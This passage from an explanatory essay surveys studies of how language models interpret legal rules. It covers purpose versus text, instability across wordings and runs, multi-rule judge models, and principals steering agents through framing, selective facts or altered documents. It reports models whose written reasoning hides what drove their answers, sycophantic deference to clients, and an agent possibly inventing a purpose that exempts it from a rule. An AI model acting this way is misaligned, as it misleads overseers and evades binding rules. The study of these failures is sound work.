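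The trend is modest, but it is the opposite of the one in people, who became more textualist when they had to wait. A designer who raises an agent's reasoning effort to make it more careful may accidentally change how it interprets rules. Under a protective-purpose filter, a model that gives less weight to a rule's words would excuse more breaches that seem harmless.

The researchers also looked at a small sample of the models' written reasoning. It tended to be textualist, even in cases like Paula's, where only the rule's purpose was defeated. It rarely mentioned the purpose, although purpose reliably affected the answers. A supervisor who read only the written reasoning might therefore think an agent was following the text when the purpose had influenced its decision.

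### Lay judgment and legal correctness

The 115 people in these experiments were members of the public, so a model that agrees with them matches lay intuition. A textualist could treat the intuitions of a large sample as reasonable evidence of what a statute's words mean. Lay intuition is much less useful for deciding what a statute protects against, because the answer may depend on precedent, as it did for the District of Columbia's car-key rule after *Ross v. Hartman*.

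The experiments also differ from a protective-purpose test because participants decided whether someone broke the rule, which the court in *Gorris v Scott* took for granted. A model could classify Louis's conduct as a violation of the restaurant's rule and, if asked, correctly add that his quiet dog caused none of the trouble the rule was meant to prevent. A model that strongly favors text in these experiments could therefore still apply a stated purpose well.

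### Recognising a judge's approach

Comparing models' readings of real opinions with those of trained lawyers is a more demanding test. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces LePhilBench, a benchmark built from US Supreme Court cases decided between 2005 and 2025. Its test set has 220 opinions, one for the Court and one dissent from each of 110 cases. Three annotators with training in legal theory answered fourteen questions about each opinion's outlook. One question asked whether the opinion followed the text or the purpose behind it, and annotators could also answer "unknown".

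On average, two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time. Their kappa was 0.474 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which researchers usually call moderate. The question about text and purpose was among the five with the highest agreement, which ranged from 76% to 81%. Annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether an opinion favoured formal or substantive equality.

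Ten models then answered the same questions. On the five questions where annotators agreed most, the models agreed with individual annotators 75% to 79% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Models also answered "unknown" more often where the annotators were divided. For most models, the most common mismatch was answering "unknown" where an annotator had picked a side, but for GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, it was picking the opposite side.

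So models can recognise a textualist or purposivist opinion about as well as law-trained readers can. This is easier than interpreting a statute, because the judge has already chosen the arguments and often names the method. The models were instructed to give the greatest weight to explicit statements about interpretation, so they could misclassify the opinions Kovner describes, in which justices relied on purpose but called it "context". Models also agreed more with the annotators when they read both the Court's opinion and the dissent, as the annotators had, but an agent interpreting a new ordinance has no opinion or dissent to read.

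### Predicting a justice's answer

The benchmark's second task is relevant to the suggestion that an agent should predict what a court would decide. A model received the facts of a case, its main legal question and a numerical profile of one unnamed justice, and had to predict whether that justice answered yes or no. To make the profiles, Zheng and colleagues had models label each justice's earlier opinions, then averaged the labels on each of the fourteen dimensions. The score for text and purpose ran from −1, for a justice who had always argued from text, to +1, for one who had always argued from purpose.

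Each case appeared twice, once for the author of the Court's opinion and once for the author of the dissent, and the correct answers were opposite. Without a profile the two versions were identical, so a model could not score above 50% overall. The average results for the ten models were:

| Whose answer the model predicted | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the Court's opinion | 90.9% | 82.9% |
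| Author of the dissent | 9.1% | 40.6% |
| Both together | 50.0% | 61.7% |

Giving models a profile of a justice's method improved every model's overall score, from under two points for GPT-5.6-Luna to 21 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reached 71%. Each of the profile's fourteen dimensions, including the one for text and purpose, helped on its own, except the justice's attitude to precedent. Models can therefore make some use of these profiles, although on average they still got most of the dissenters wrong.

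Without a profile, agreement with the Supreme Court was 90.9%, while always giving the more common of the two answers would have matched it only 57% of the time. Zheng and colleagues attribute the high agreement mostly to recall. The Court had decided every case by June 2025, and the models came out in 2026, so their training data probably included the decisions or discussion of them. The result is therefore weak evidence that an agent could predict how the Court will rule in a new case.

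The models might instead have reasoned their way to the majority's position because it was legally stronger. The benchmark can't rule this out, but it seems unlikely to explain much of the result, since every case was close enough for at least one justice to dissent. Testing the models on decisions issued after their training would show how much of their accuracy remains. Until someone does this, the accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well an agent could predict a ruling on a rule that no court has considered, such as a town's new ordinance on parking delivery vans.

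### Models in the judge's seat

Other researchers have asked models to decide cases themselves. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that others had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which varied in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had shown the same pattern, while the judges were influenced by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like the judges, but none worked, and they concluded that it was a "formalist" judge.

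Posner discussed another experiment in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The experiment concerned choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner still thought the models' formalism might be a weakness, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

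Ignoring a defendant's appealing life story usually helps a model reach the legally correct answer but sometimes makes it worse at predicting what real courts do, so whether doing so is a weakness depends on the standard of reliability. Posner attributes this gap to the models' training on published opinions, which give the official reasons for a decision but not necessarily the motives behind it.

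These experiments don't show that models ignore purpose, because sympathy for a defendant is different from the aim of a statute, and a formalist can follow a precedent that defines that aim. GPT-4o is now an old model, though the experiments with newer models gave broadly similar results. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with people on 25 questions about whether conduct was legally reasonable. The models' answers broadly matched people's but were more uniform, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Their answers were also more favourable to the government and to corporations. If this tendency extends to judgments about purpose, it would be a problem for agents that work for companies, because they would favour the company's position before considering any arguments.

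*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, can be used to compare kinds of mistake. It covers 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One recorded the court's decision, one applied the statute rigidly, ignoring the circumstances, and one relied on grounds that the law did not support. Models then decided 128 of the cases, and the researchers checked which of the three judgments each model's outcome was closest to.

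| Model | Closest to the actual judgment | Closest to the rigid one | Closest to the unsupported one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

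The first four are commercial models, and the other three have weights that anyone can download. When the commercial models missed, they usually fell back on the statute's default outcome (39 of 53 misses), while the open-weight models more often relied on unsupported grounds. The percentages for the best models rest on very few cases. GPT-5.6 missed only eight, and Gemini's twelve misses split seven to five, which is too even to show a preference.

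The comparison used only the outcome and the length of the sentence, so a model could come close to the actual judgment for bad reasons. The rigid judgments ignored the circumstances of the offence, which is different from ignoring the statute's purpose. Still, rigidity and unsupported reasoning would have different effects in an agent that filters laws by purpose. A rigid agent will tend to obey a rule that it could have set aside. An agent that argues from unsupported grounds may invent a purpose that exempts it from the rule, so the cheaper open-weight models seem riskier for this job.

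### Applying a purpose and finding one

German legal theory separates two tasks that are easy to confuse in these experiments. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* explains that interpretation settles what a provision means for an open-ended range of cases, while subsumption determines whether the facts of one case fall under it. Nunes and colleagues did most of the interpreting for their participants by stating each rule's purpose. The participants did not have to work out that purpose, but they still had to decide how much it should count against the rule's words.

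Changing the purpose shows how much that sentence contributes. A restaurant might ban dogs for several reasons, and each gives a different answer about the same two customers:

| Why the restaurant bans dogs | Does the quiet service dog defeat the purpose? | Does the squawking parrot? |
|---|---|---|
| To stop unruly pets from making noise | No | Yes |
| To protect customers who are allergic to dogs | Yes | No |
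| To keep animals away from food | Yes | Yes |

A model could apply all three purposes flawlessly and still be unable to identify which one the owner had in mind, since the notice doesn't state it. Similarly, Edgerton and Githler reached different conclusions about the car-key rules because they disagreed about what the rules were for.

The benchmarks built from judicial opinions come somewhat closer to real interpretation, but they use text in which a court has already interpreted the statute. One passage in the German benchmark concerns whether a leave law in the state of Bremen covered postal employees, who belonged to a different administration. Nobody had expressly said in the legislature's deliberations that it did. The Federal Constitutional Court relied on the law's wording and on a statement in the deliberations that it should apply to all employees in Bremen's territory. It concluded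 that coverage depended on the place of work rather than the employer.

This benchmark gives a model the court's paragraph, and the model has to label the sentence about the deliberations as an argument from history. An agent would have to find that statement in the parliamentary record, decide whether it outweighed the silence about postal workers, and describe the protected class in its own words. Models often overlook arguments when they have to pick out every one in a passage, even when they are given the court's reasoning, so the benchmark has a separate question for each sentence. An agent reading a committee report would have no such questions to direct it to the relevant sentences.

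Testers could measure whether a model can find a rule's purpose by changing the restaurant experiment. They could replace the sentence that states the purpose with a short record, such as a title, a committee report and two speeches that support different aims. The rule and its record should be invented, since a model may recall how a court resolved a real one. Each model would answer once with the record and once with the purpose stated. If it handled Louis and Paula correctly only when told the purpose, it would be struggling to find the purpose rather than to apply it. Some records should be evenly balanced, with "the evidence does not settle it" as the correct answer, because a model that confidently names one purpose there would do the same with a real statute on which courts disagree.

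## Consistency across wordings, runs and models

When the record is evenly balanced, a model may confidently name one purpose and then name a different one the next time. For example, the courier firm's dispatch agent has to decide whether the rule against leaving keys in parked vans protects people in the street. Its answer could change if a manager asks "Is this rule only about theft?" instead of "Does this rule protect pedestrians?", if the agent runs the identical question again, or if the firm switches to another company's model. These inconsistencies have different causes, and a model can do well on one kind and badly on another.

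### Why the answers vary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software then usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, which controls randomness, the token's probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*.

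How much a model's answers vary over repeated runs depends on the temperature setting as well as on how evenly its probabilities are split between the answers. If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "yes" to about 69%, and at 0 the model always answers "yes". Scher (2025), in *Beyond Words*, therefore reads a model's probabilities directly instead of counting its answers.

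Commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, suggest some likely reasons, though they could not check them on proprietary systems. Computers round numbers when they do arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers also spread requests over many machines, whose hardware and workload differ. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of its reasoning then follows from that word.

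Rewording a question changes the input, so it changes the probability of each answer even on a perfectly repeatable system. Models also have biases unrelated to the case, such as favouring whichever option comes first, and they often handle negation badly. These biases vary with a model's size and training, and the same kind of training can have opposite effects on different models. In an experiment by Purushothama and colleagues, instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, made one mid-sized Llama model answer "not covered" to all 138 insurance questions but made a larger Llama model answer "covered" about twice as often.

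### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

That experiment is the most systematic test of rewording in legal interpretation. The researchers gave 15 models 138 scenarios, each containing a term from an insurance policy and a description of a loss, and asked whether the policy covered the loss, given how ordinary speakers would understand the term. In one scenario, a satnav is damaged in a car accident and the policy covers "car accessories". The researchers put every scenario to each model in nine formats. In some they reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", and in others they asked whether the customer was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered options A and B in either order. The facts and the policy stayed the same, and the researchers allowed for negation when they compared the answers.

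All nine formats produced the same answer in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a scenario. The table shows, for three of the models, how many of the nine formats produced the more common answer. The last row shows what coin flips would produce on average.

| Model | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | All 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 9 | 57 | 63 | 5 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 25 | 33 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
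| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 129 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 68 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than random guessing, but in 133 of the 138 scenarios at least one format reversed its answer. The smallest Llama model answered "covered" to every plain yes-or-no question, yet its answers split almost evenly across the formats. Its answers depended on the format rather than the facts. Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to stopped clocks, and six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 92% of the plain questions.

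The share of scenarios classified as covered varied widely across the nine formats, from 4% to 83% for the untuned 70B Llama model and from 1% to 93% for the instruction-tuned version. Adding a negation to the statement that the model had to agree with changed the two versions' shares by 44 and 46 percentage points.

Some of these formats also confuse people, such as asking whether you disagree that someone is not covered. Four awkward formats produced two thirds of the minority answers. Even without them, the remaining formats all produced the same answer in only a third of cases.

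The researchers also compared the models with 1,338 people who had judged the same scenarios, about 30 per scenario. They measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a model's probabilities account for. Even with the best format for each model, only GPT-4 (0.60) and the instruction-tuned 70B Llama (0.52) scored above 0.5. With a cut-off fitted to the human data, GPT-4's probabilities matched the majority of people 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers water escaping from "an internal source". GPT-4's probabilities strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

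These models are now outdated. Purushothama and colleagues mostly chose models with little training beyond the initial stage, in which a model is trained on huge amounts of text, because they were testing a claim about that stage. Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta had suggested that training on so much text could make models useful guides to how people ordinarily use words. A later study by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider found that GPT-5, with its reasoning mode on, was fairly robust to rewording, but its answers still didn't track people's closely. *Speaking of Language* (2026) likewise reports that leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than small ones, though they still sometimes give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question.

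### Confident answers in both directions

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi used far fewer questions but many more rewordings, having a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes. Scher recounts that GPT-4o was sometimes completely confident in one answer and, after a slight rewording, just as confident in the opposite one. Purushothama and colleagues point out that machine-written paraphrases sometimes change the wording substantially, so a few of the reversals may be reasonable responses to a different question, though that would not explain complete confidence in both answers.

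Scher adapted Choi's method to eight cases that the federal appeals court for the western states decided between 2023 and early 2025. He gave GPT-4 Turbo, a model without web access, 100 paraphrases of the disputed question in each case and asked for a number from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). He averaged the model's likeliest answers, weighted by their probabilities, and treated an average in the middle of the scale as a finding that the text was ambiguous. The model's result on ambiguity differed from the court's in four of the eight cases.

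Some of the agreements between the model and the courts were accidental. In one case, Amazon workers wanted pay for time spent in security queues, and the court found the phrase "time of authorized attendance" ambiguous. The model's average answer was 66, which Scher counted as a match. But its answers clustered around 0, 50 and 100, so the average came partly from firm, opposite answers to different paraphrases. In another case, a tax statute made people liable if they "receive", or have on the date of someone's death, property from the estate. The court and the model both treated the text as clear, but the court held that the date applied only to "have", while the model overwhelmingly applied it to both verbs.

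Eight cases are too few to support a general error rate, and GPT-4 Turbo is long superseded. But the study shows a problem that can arise when testing any model. If a tester averages an agent's answers about whether the key rule protects pedestrians, a score of 50% might mean that the agent rates the question as close each time, or that it answers with certainty each time but switches between yes and no.

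### Asking the identical question again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested consistency across repeated runs on 500 questions from federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case in five paragraphs, changing the names and including the best arguments for each side. Three other models then each said which party should win, answering every question 20 times at a temperature of 0.

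| Model | Questions with at least one reversal | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 runs reversed the answer, so these percentages are higher than the chance that two runs of the same question disagree. If a model picks one side with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 42% when the model splits 14 to 6, but under 10% when it splits 19 to 1. GPT-4o and Gemini had disproportionately many 19-to-1 splits.

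The researchers also tested o1 itself, which they could run only at a temperature of 1, and it reversed its answer on 14 of 50 questions. All four models are now obsolete, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The test is still worth repeating, because a legal expert who compared pairs of written answers in which a model had reached opposite results found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The model had just weighed the arguments differently. A supervisor who read one run of an agent's reasoning about a statute's purpose might find it persuasive without learning that the next run would argue the opposite equally well.

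Most questions that were unstable for one model were not unstable for the others. All three models were unstable on 24 questions, compared with the roughly 11 or 12 expected if instability were independent across models. Instability in a single model is therefore only weak evidence of how hard a question is.

Even rare reversals matter when an agent handles the same question every day. If an agent is right 98% of the time about whether the key rule protects pedestrians, and its runs are independent, the chance that it is right on 50 consecutive days is only about 36%. A benchmark that asks each question once would show only the 98%. If the errors are instead concentrated in a few questions, the agent will be reliable on most statutes but not on those few, and a tester has to repeat every question to find them.

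### Agreement between models

Studies conflict on whether different models agree with each other. Choi put the same ordinary-meaning questions to eight models and 1,007 people. According to Scher, the agreement score was 0.051 for the models, close to zero, and 0.285 for the people. But *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found much more disagreement between people than between models, across several model families, settings and prompts. The questions may explain part of the difference, since some of Choi's were deliberately divisive, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The choice of models probably matters too, because small or lightly trained ones can give the same answer whatever they are asked, as in the insurance experiment.

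Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent people. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's tests, each pair of models chose the same party in 70% to 79% of cases, although no model agreed with the courts in even 54% of them. The researchers suggest that the models had learned from similar material, or that the summaries accidentally favoured one side. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* reports a survey on legal reasonableness in which, on a question about detaining an immigrant, a model's rating was higher than a person's in about 94% of all possible pairings. Only four of the 25 questions showed a gap that extreme, but on those, asking several models would mostly have repeated the same difference from human opinion.

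Models can also agree with one another but differ from a court. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the court had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. Judge Newsom asked three models what the phrase ordinarily means, ten times each. The answers varied slightly in wording, but they consistently defined the phrase as involving bodily contact or a physical device. The court, including Newsom, held that pointing the gun was enough.

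### Reading one rule among many

A more recent experiment varied whether models applied rules together or separately, a change that a designer might not think of as rewording. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) studied judge models, which assess whether conduct breaks a rule. They used 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, and 500 conversations between users and AI systems. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged each conversation against the whole set of rules and against each rule separately.

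If breaking any rule breaks the set, judging the rules one at a time should give the same result as judging them all together. Liao and colleagues score "yes, violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, so the verdict on the whole set should equal the highest verdict on any single rule. Often it did not. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the AI system replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it saw all 57 rules.

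Depending on the model, between 65% and 79% of the rules produced a statistically significant change, almost always towards leniency. Many were rules of style, such as "be warm", but every model was also less likely to find a breach of a safety rule against pursuing goals other than those the AI system had been given. The models judged individual rules differently because of the surrounding ones. Errors in combining the verdicts don't explain the change, because when the models had to list a verdict on every rule before judging the whole set, the overall verdict nearly always followed from the list.

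The mismatch between the two procedures grew from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of that growth would come simply from having more rules. If a model wrongly found a breach in 2% of its separate judgments, and the errors were independent, it would find at least one false breach among 57 rules about 68% of the time. Comparing individual rules avoids this problem and shows the same leniency. Neither comparison shows which verdict was right. Lawyers also read a provision alongside those around it, which sometimes do narrow its meaning. Liao and colleagues object mainly that the models narrow rules without saying so, which makes a rule negotiable even when its author meant it to be absolute.

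Requiring the models to go through the rules one by one reduced inconsistency in three of them but increased it in two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Training worked better. The researchers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, to reward one model, Gemma 4 31B, when its verdict on the whole set matched the verdict implied by its earlier verdicts on the individual rules. On new conversations, its inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules, and it made the model reason longer about each rule.

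This training makes the model stricter when it sees many rules together, but not necessarily more accurate. The researchers say they could instead have trained the separate verdicts to match the verdict on the whole set, which would have made the model consistently lenient. Someone has to decide which reading is correct before training a model to repeat it. Liao and colleagues also had a program rewrite the rules to add explicit priorities and exemptions. The two best rewrites made the same model consistent on 18% and 21% of conversations where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on 4% where it had been consistent.

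An agent that reads statutes needs the whole act to find its purpose clause, but loading more provisions may make it less likely to find that any of them applies. The rules in the experiment were instructions for chatbots, and the models never had to identify a purpose, so the size of this effect for statutes is unknown. A tester could measure it by giving an agent the key rule alone, then within its chapter, then within the full traffic code.

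### How far the results apply to purpose

No published study appears to test whether models attribute the same purpose to a statute across wordings, runs and models. Most existing studies test models on what a phrase ordinarily means or who should win a case. Several used models that were already old, and some deliberately chose hard questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, for example, kept only cases that had divided a panel of judges. A current model might well give the same answer every time if asked about the purpose of the 1869 livestock Act, whose title mentions contagious diseases.

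The causes of inconsistency still apply, though, and questions about purpose allow more varied answers. An insurance customer is either covered or not, but a purpose can be described at many levels of generality. A tester would have to decide whether "prevent car theft" and "keep reckless drivers out of other people's cars" are the same finding. It is easier to specify the victim and the harm and ask whether the rule covers them, which is also closer to the decision the agent has to make.

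Besides identifying a statute's purpose, an agent has to find the evidence, choose a method and apply the purpose, and any of these four steps could come out differently between runs. If each came out the same way in 95% of runs, independently of the others, all four would do so in only 81%. Some of the differences would cancel out or not affect the result. But a search that finds a committee report in one run and misses it in another could change a finding even if the model itself were perfectly stable.

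Different models can also interpret the same instruction differently, as He and colleagues found with the written principles developers use to guide AI systems. A designer who has tested one model therefore cannot assume its successor will identify the same protected class.

### The case against models as interpreters

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that judges should not yet use language models to interpret legal texts. One of the two gaps they identify, the "reliability gap", is the kind of instability that the experiments measure. They compare asking a model once to running a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. The result might be interesting, but repeating the survey would give a different one.

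Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that an "epistemic gap" would remain even if a model's answers never changed, because the method might be measuring the wrong thing. They give the example of a large, careful survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is. Advocates of using models point to the amount of text the models were trained on, their agreement with other methods, or how persuasive or predictable their answers are. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that none of these shows that an answer came from sound legal reasoning. A judge's opinion carries weight partly because the judge worked from the sources to the conclusion, while a model can produce a convincing opinion without doing so.

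The reliability objection applies to findings of purpose largely unchanged, but the epistemic objection applies differently. When a model reports ordinary meaning, its answer is supposed to represent how a community uses words, so the obvious check is to ask the community. A finding about purpose rests on particular documents, so anyone can check whether the committee report says what the agent claims. This makes the epistemic gap easier to narrow, but a well-written explanation is weak evidence until someone has checked the documents behind it.

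Those who favour using models reply that perfection is the wrong standard because people are inconsistent too, as the split over the car-key statutes shows. *Generative Gap Filling* makes this argument by reanalysing Choi's own data. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points, while a typical individual differed from it by 21 to 23. On those questions, a model was about as good a guide to general opinion as one person picked at random. Eric Martínez, whose study Purushothama and colleagues discuss, found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from real cases, and concluded that models can track ordinary readers at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar figures, because a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time gives no reliable sign of which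 answers are wrong.

On some tests, models are more consistent than people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which covers surveys rather than law, reports that people give matching answers to paraphrased questions about 85% of the time. Eight of the nine models tested did so every time, and the ninth, Scout, did so about 90% of the time. But on another test, Scout repeated its answers about 93% of the time and still contradicted itself on opposing statements about personality about 21% of the time. An agent could similarly say in every run that the key rule protects pedestrians and also agree in every run that it exists only to prevent theft.

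Inconsistency in an agent also has different consequences from inconsistency in humans. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour note in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) that people tend to treat a model's polished answer as final and usually have no procedure for contesting it. When two runs of an agent produce different answers, the firm may see only the one the agent acted on.

The comparison with judges helps models most where a statute's purpose is open to real dispute. Edgerton and Githler read similar key rules in opposite ways, so an agent that wavered between their views would be wavering between positions that judges have held. But each judge had reasons that bore on the rule. An agent that changes its answer because the options came in a different order has no such reason, and the change would be a defect even if judges disagreed about every statute.

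## How a principal can influence the finding

An agent that answers inconsistently will sometimes ignore a statute that should bind it and sometimes obey one it could have set aside. Its principal gains only from the first kind of error, because under a protective-purpose filter the agent is free to carry out the order if it finds that the statute protects nobody the task might hurt.

This incentive can raise the error rate even if the principal is honest. Suppose a rule should stop the agent in 100 tasks, and the agent wrongly ignores it in five. The principal gets what it wanted in those five and has no reason to look into them. If it challenges the agent's refusals in the other 95 and the agent gives way in one out of ten, the agent will break the rule in 14 or 15 tasks instead of five. A manager who sincerely thinks the agent is being pedantic would have this effect by complaining only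 about refusals.

No published experiment appears to test whether a principal can change a model's finding about whom a statute protects. The existing experiments use related tasks, such as explaining what a phrase ordinarily means or choosing the crime that fits a set of facts. They show how models can be led to a wrong answer, but this could happen more or less often with questions about a statute's purpose.

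### Framing the question

Rewording a question can change a model's answer by accident, so a principal can also look for wording that produces the answer it wants. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, using questions that still looked neutral. They started from questions that Judge Newsom had put to chatbots in *Deleon*, a case about the phrase "physically restrained", and in an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping".

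One test used Ministral, a small open model, with a low temperature and a fixed random seed so that others could reproduce its answers exactly. Asked whether installing a trampoline was landscaping, the model answered that it could be. When the prompt also included "If not, what would you call it?", the model answered that such work was not typically landscaping. Asked for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", it described physical force or physical means. Asked what kinds of meanings the phrase has, it listed six, including a feeling of being held back emotionally.

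Waldon and colleagues call the search for a convenient wording "prompt shopping" and compare it to judges picking whichever dictionary supports the result they want. Their test covers one small model and two phrases, with a single answer to each question, so some of the difference could be chance. They present it as a demonstration that the problem exists, and it doesn't show how common it is. The test also concerns ordinary meaning rather than a statute's purpose.

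*SWAY* (2026) tested six models on moral disputes, preferences and open debates, though not on law. The models mostly agreed more with a position after a nudge towards it than after a nudge away from it. On the moral disputes, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet to 0.52 for Mistral, where zero would mean no effect. On the debates, Claude Haiku moved slightly against the nudge. The effect was much stronger for preferences, and the paper suggests this is because they are the most ambiguous. If so, a principal's framing would matter most for statutes whose purpose is open to dispute.

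### Choosing the facts

A principal can also change the result without mentioning the law. The courier firm might tell its agent that drivers will leave their keys only in vans parked in a private yard, but omit that teenagers often get into the yard. The agent could then correctly identify the purpose of the rule about keys and still conclude that nobody was at risk.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models deal with one-sided accounts. Each of 26 models played a lawyer interviewing simulated clients, using 461 real Chinese and American cases. The clients described events as they believed them to be, but on about 69% of the facts, the court record showed that this belief was legally incomplete or poorly supported by evidence. After at most ten exchanges, the model wrote a legal memo. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.576 out of 1 for asking the questions that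 legal experts considered necessary and 0.562 for its legal reasoning.

In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a memo that covered 95% of the relevant facts, and the client interview supported every claim in it. But the model adopted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, without first checking whether a contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus. The memo scored zero on the legal issues. A supervisor who only compared the memo with what the client had said would have found nothing wrong.

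Clients who challenged the model hurt its performance less than clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk. When one client gave short, evasive answers, Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps with assumptions that strengthened the client's case. An agent might similarly assume that a yard is secure because its principal never mentioned trespassers.

Zhang and colleagues describe these failures as legal sycophancy. Their scores can't fully separate deference from weak legal reasoning, since a model that failed to think of a better theory would also use the client's. The distinction matters little for an agent, because it adopts the principal's theory in both cases.

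### Choosing the legal materials

A firm could give its agent *People v. Hammond*, which treats the rule against leaving keys in an unattended car as a measure against theft, and leave out *Ross v. Hartman*, which treats it as protecting people in the street. Both decisions are real, so checking for invented citations would not reveal the omission.

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested cruder interference on seven models. Each model answered 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how pieces of EU legislation affect one another, for example whether one repeals another. The models answered first without documents, then with the genuine texts, and then with texts whose dates, exceptions or relationships between provisions had been changed to point to a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt allowed models to discount anything that seemed misleading.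 Four of the models scored as follows.

| Model | No documents | Genuine documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Each question had four options, so random guessing would have scored 25%. Gemini had answered 70.5% of the questions correctly without any documents, so the altered texts must have made it switch from a correct answer to a wrong one on more than half of all the questions. Some of its errors were reasonable, since a reader with no other information would trust an official-looking text.

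Molfetta and colleagues argue that models are more vulnerable in law than in medicine. Their figures only partly support this, since four of the seven models scored even lower with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones. The legal questions were about whether legislation was valid and where it applied. Alterations to a provision's exceptions came closest to a dispute over purpose, because they changed what the provision covered.

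In *J&H*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how real but irrelevant law affects models' answers. Five models read descriptions of Chinese criminal cases and chose the right crime from four similar ones. Adding the statute for one of the wrong crimes reduced every model's accuracy. The accuracy of Farui, a model specialised in law, fell only from 84.9% to 82.4%, but that of a Chinese version of Llama 3 fell from 67.9% to 47.1%. For four of the five models, naming the wrong crime in the question lowered accuracy more than adding its statute. These models are several generations old, and the task was to classify conduct rather than to find a law's purpose.

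### Standing instructions

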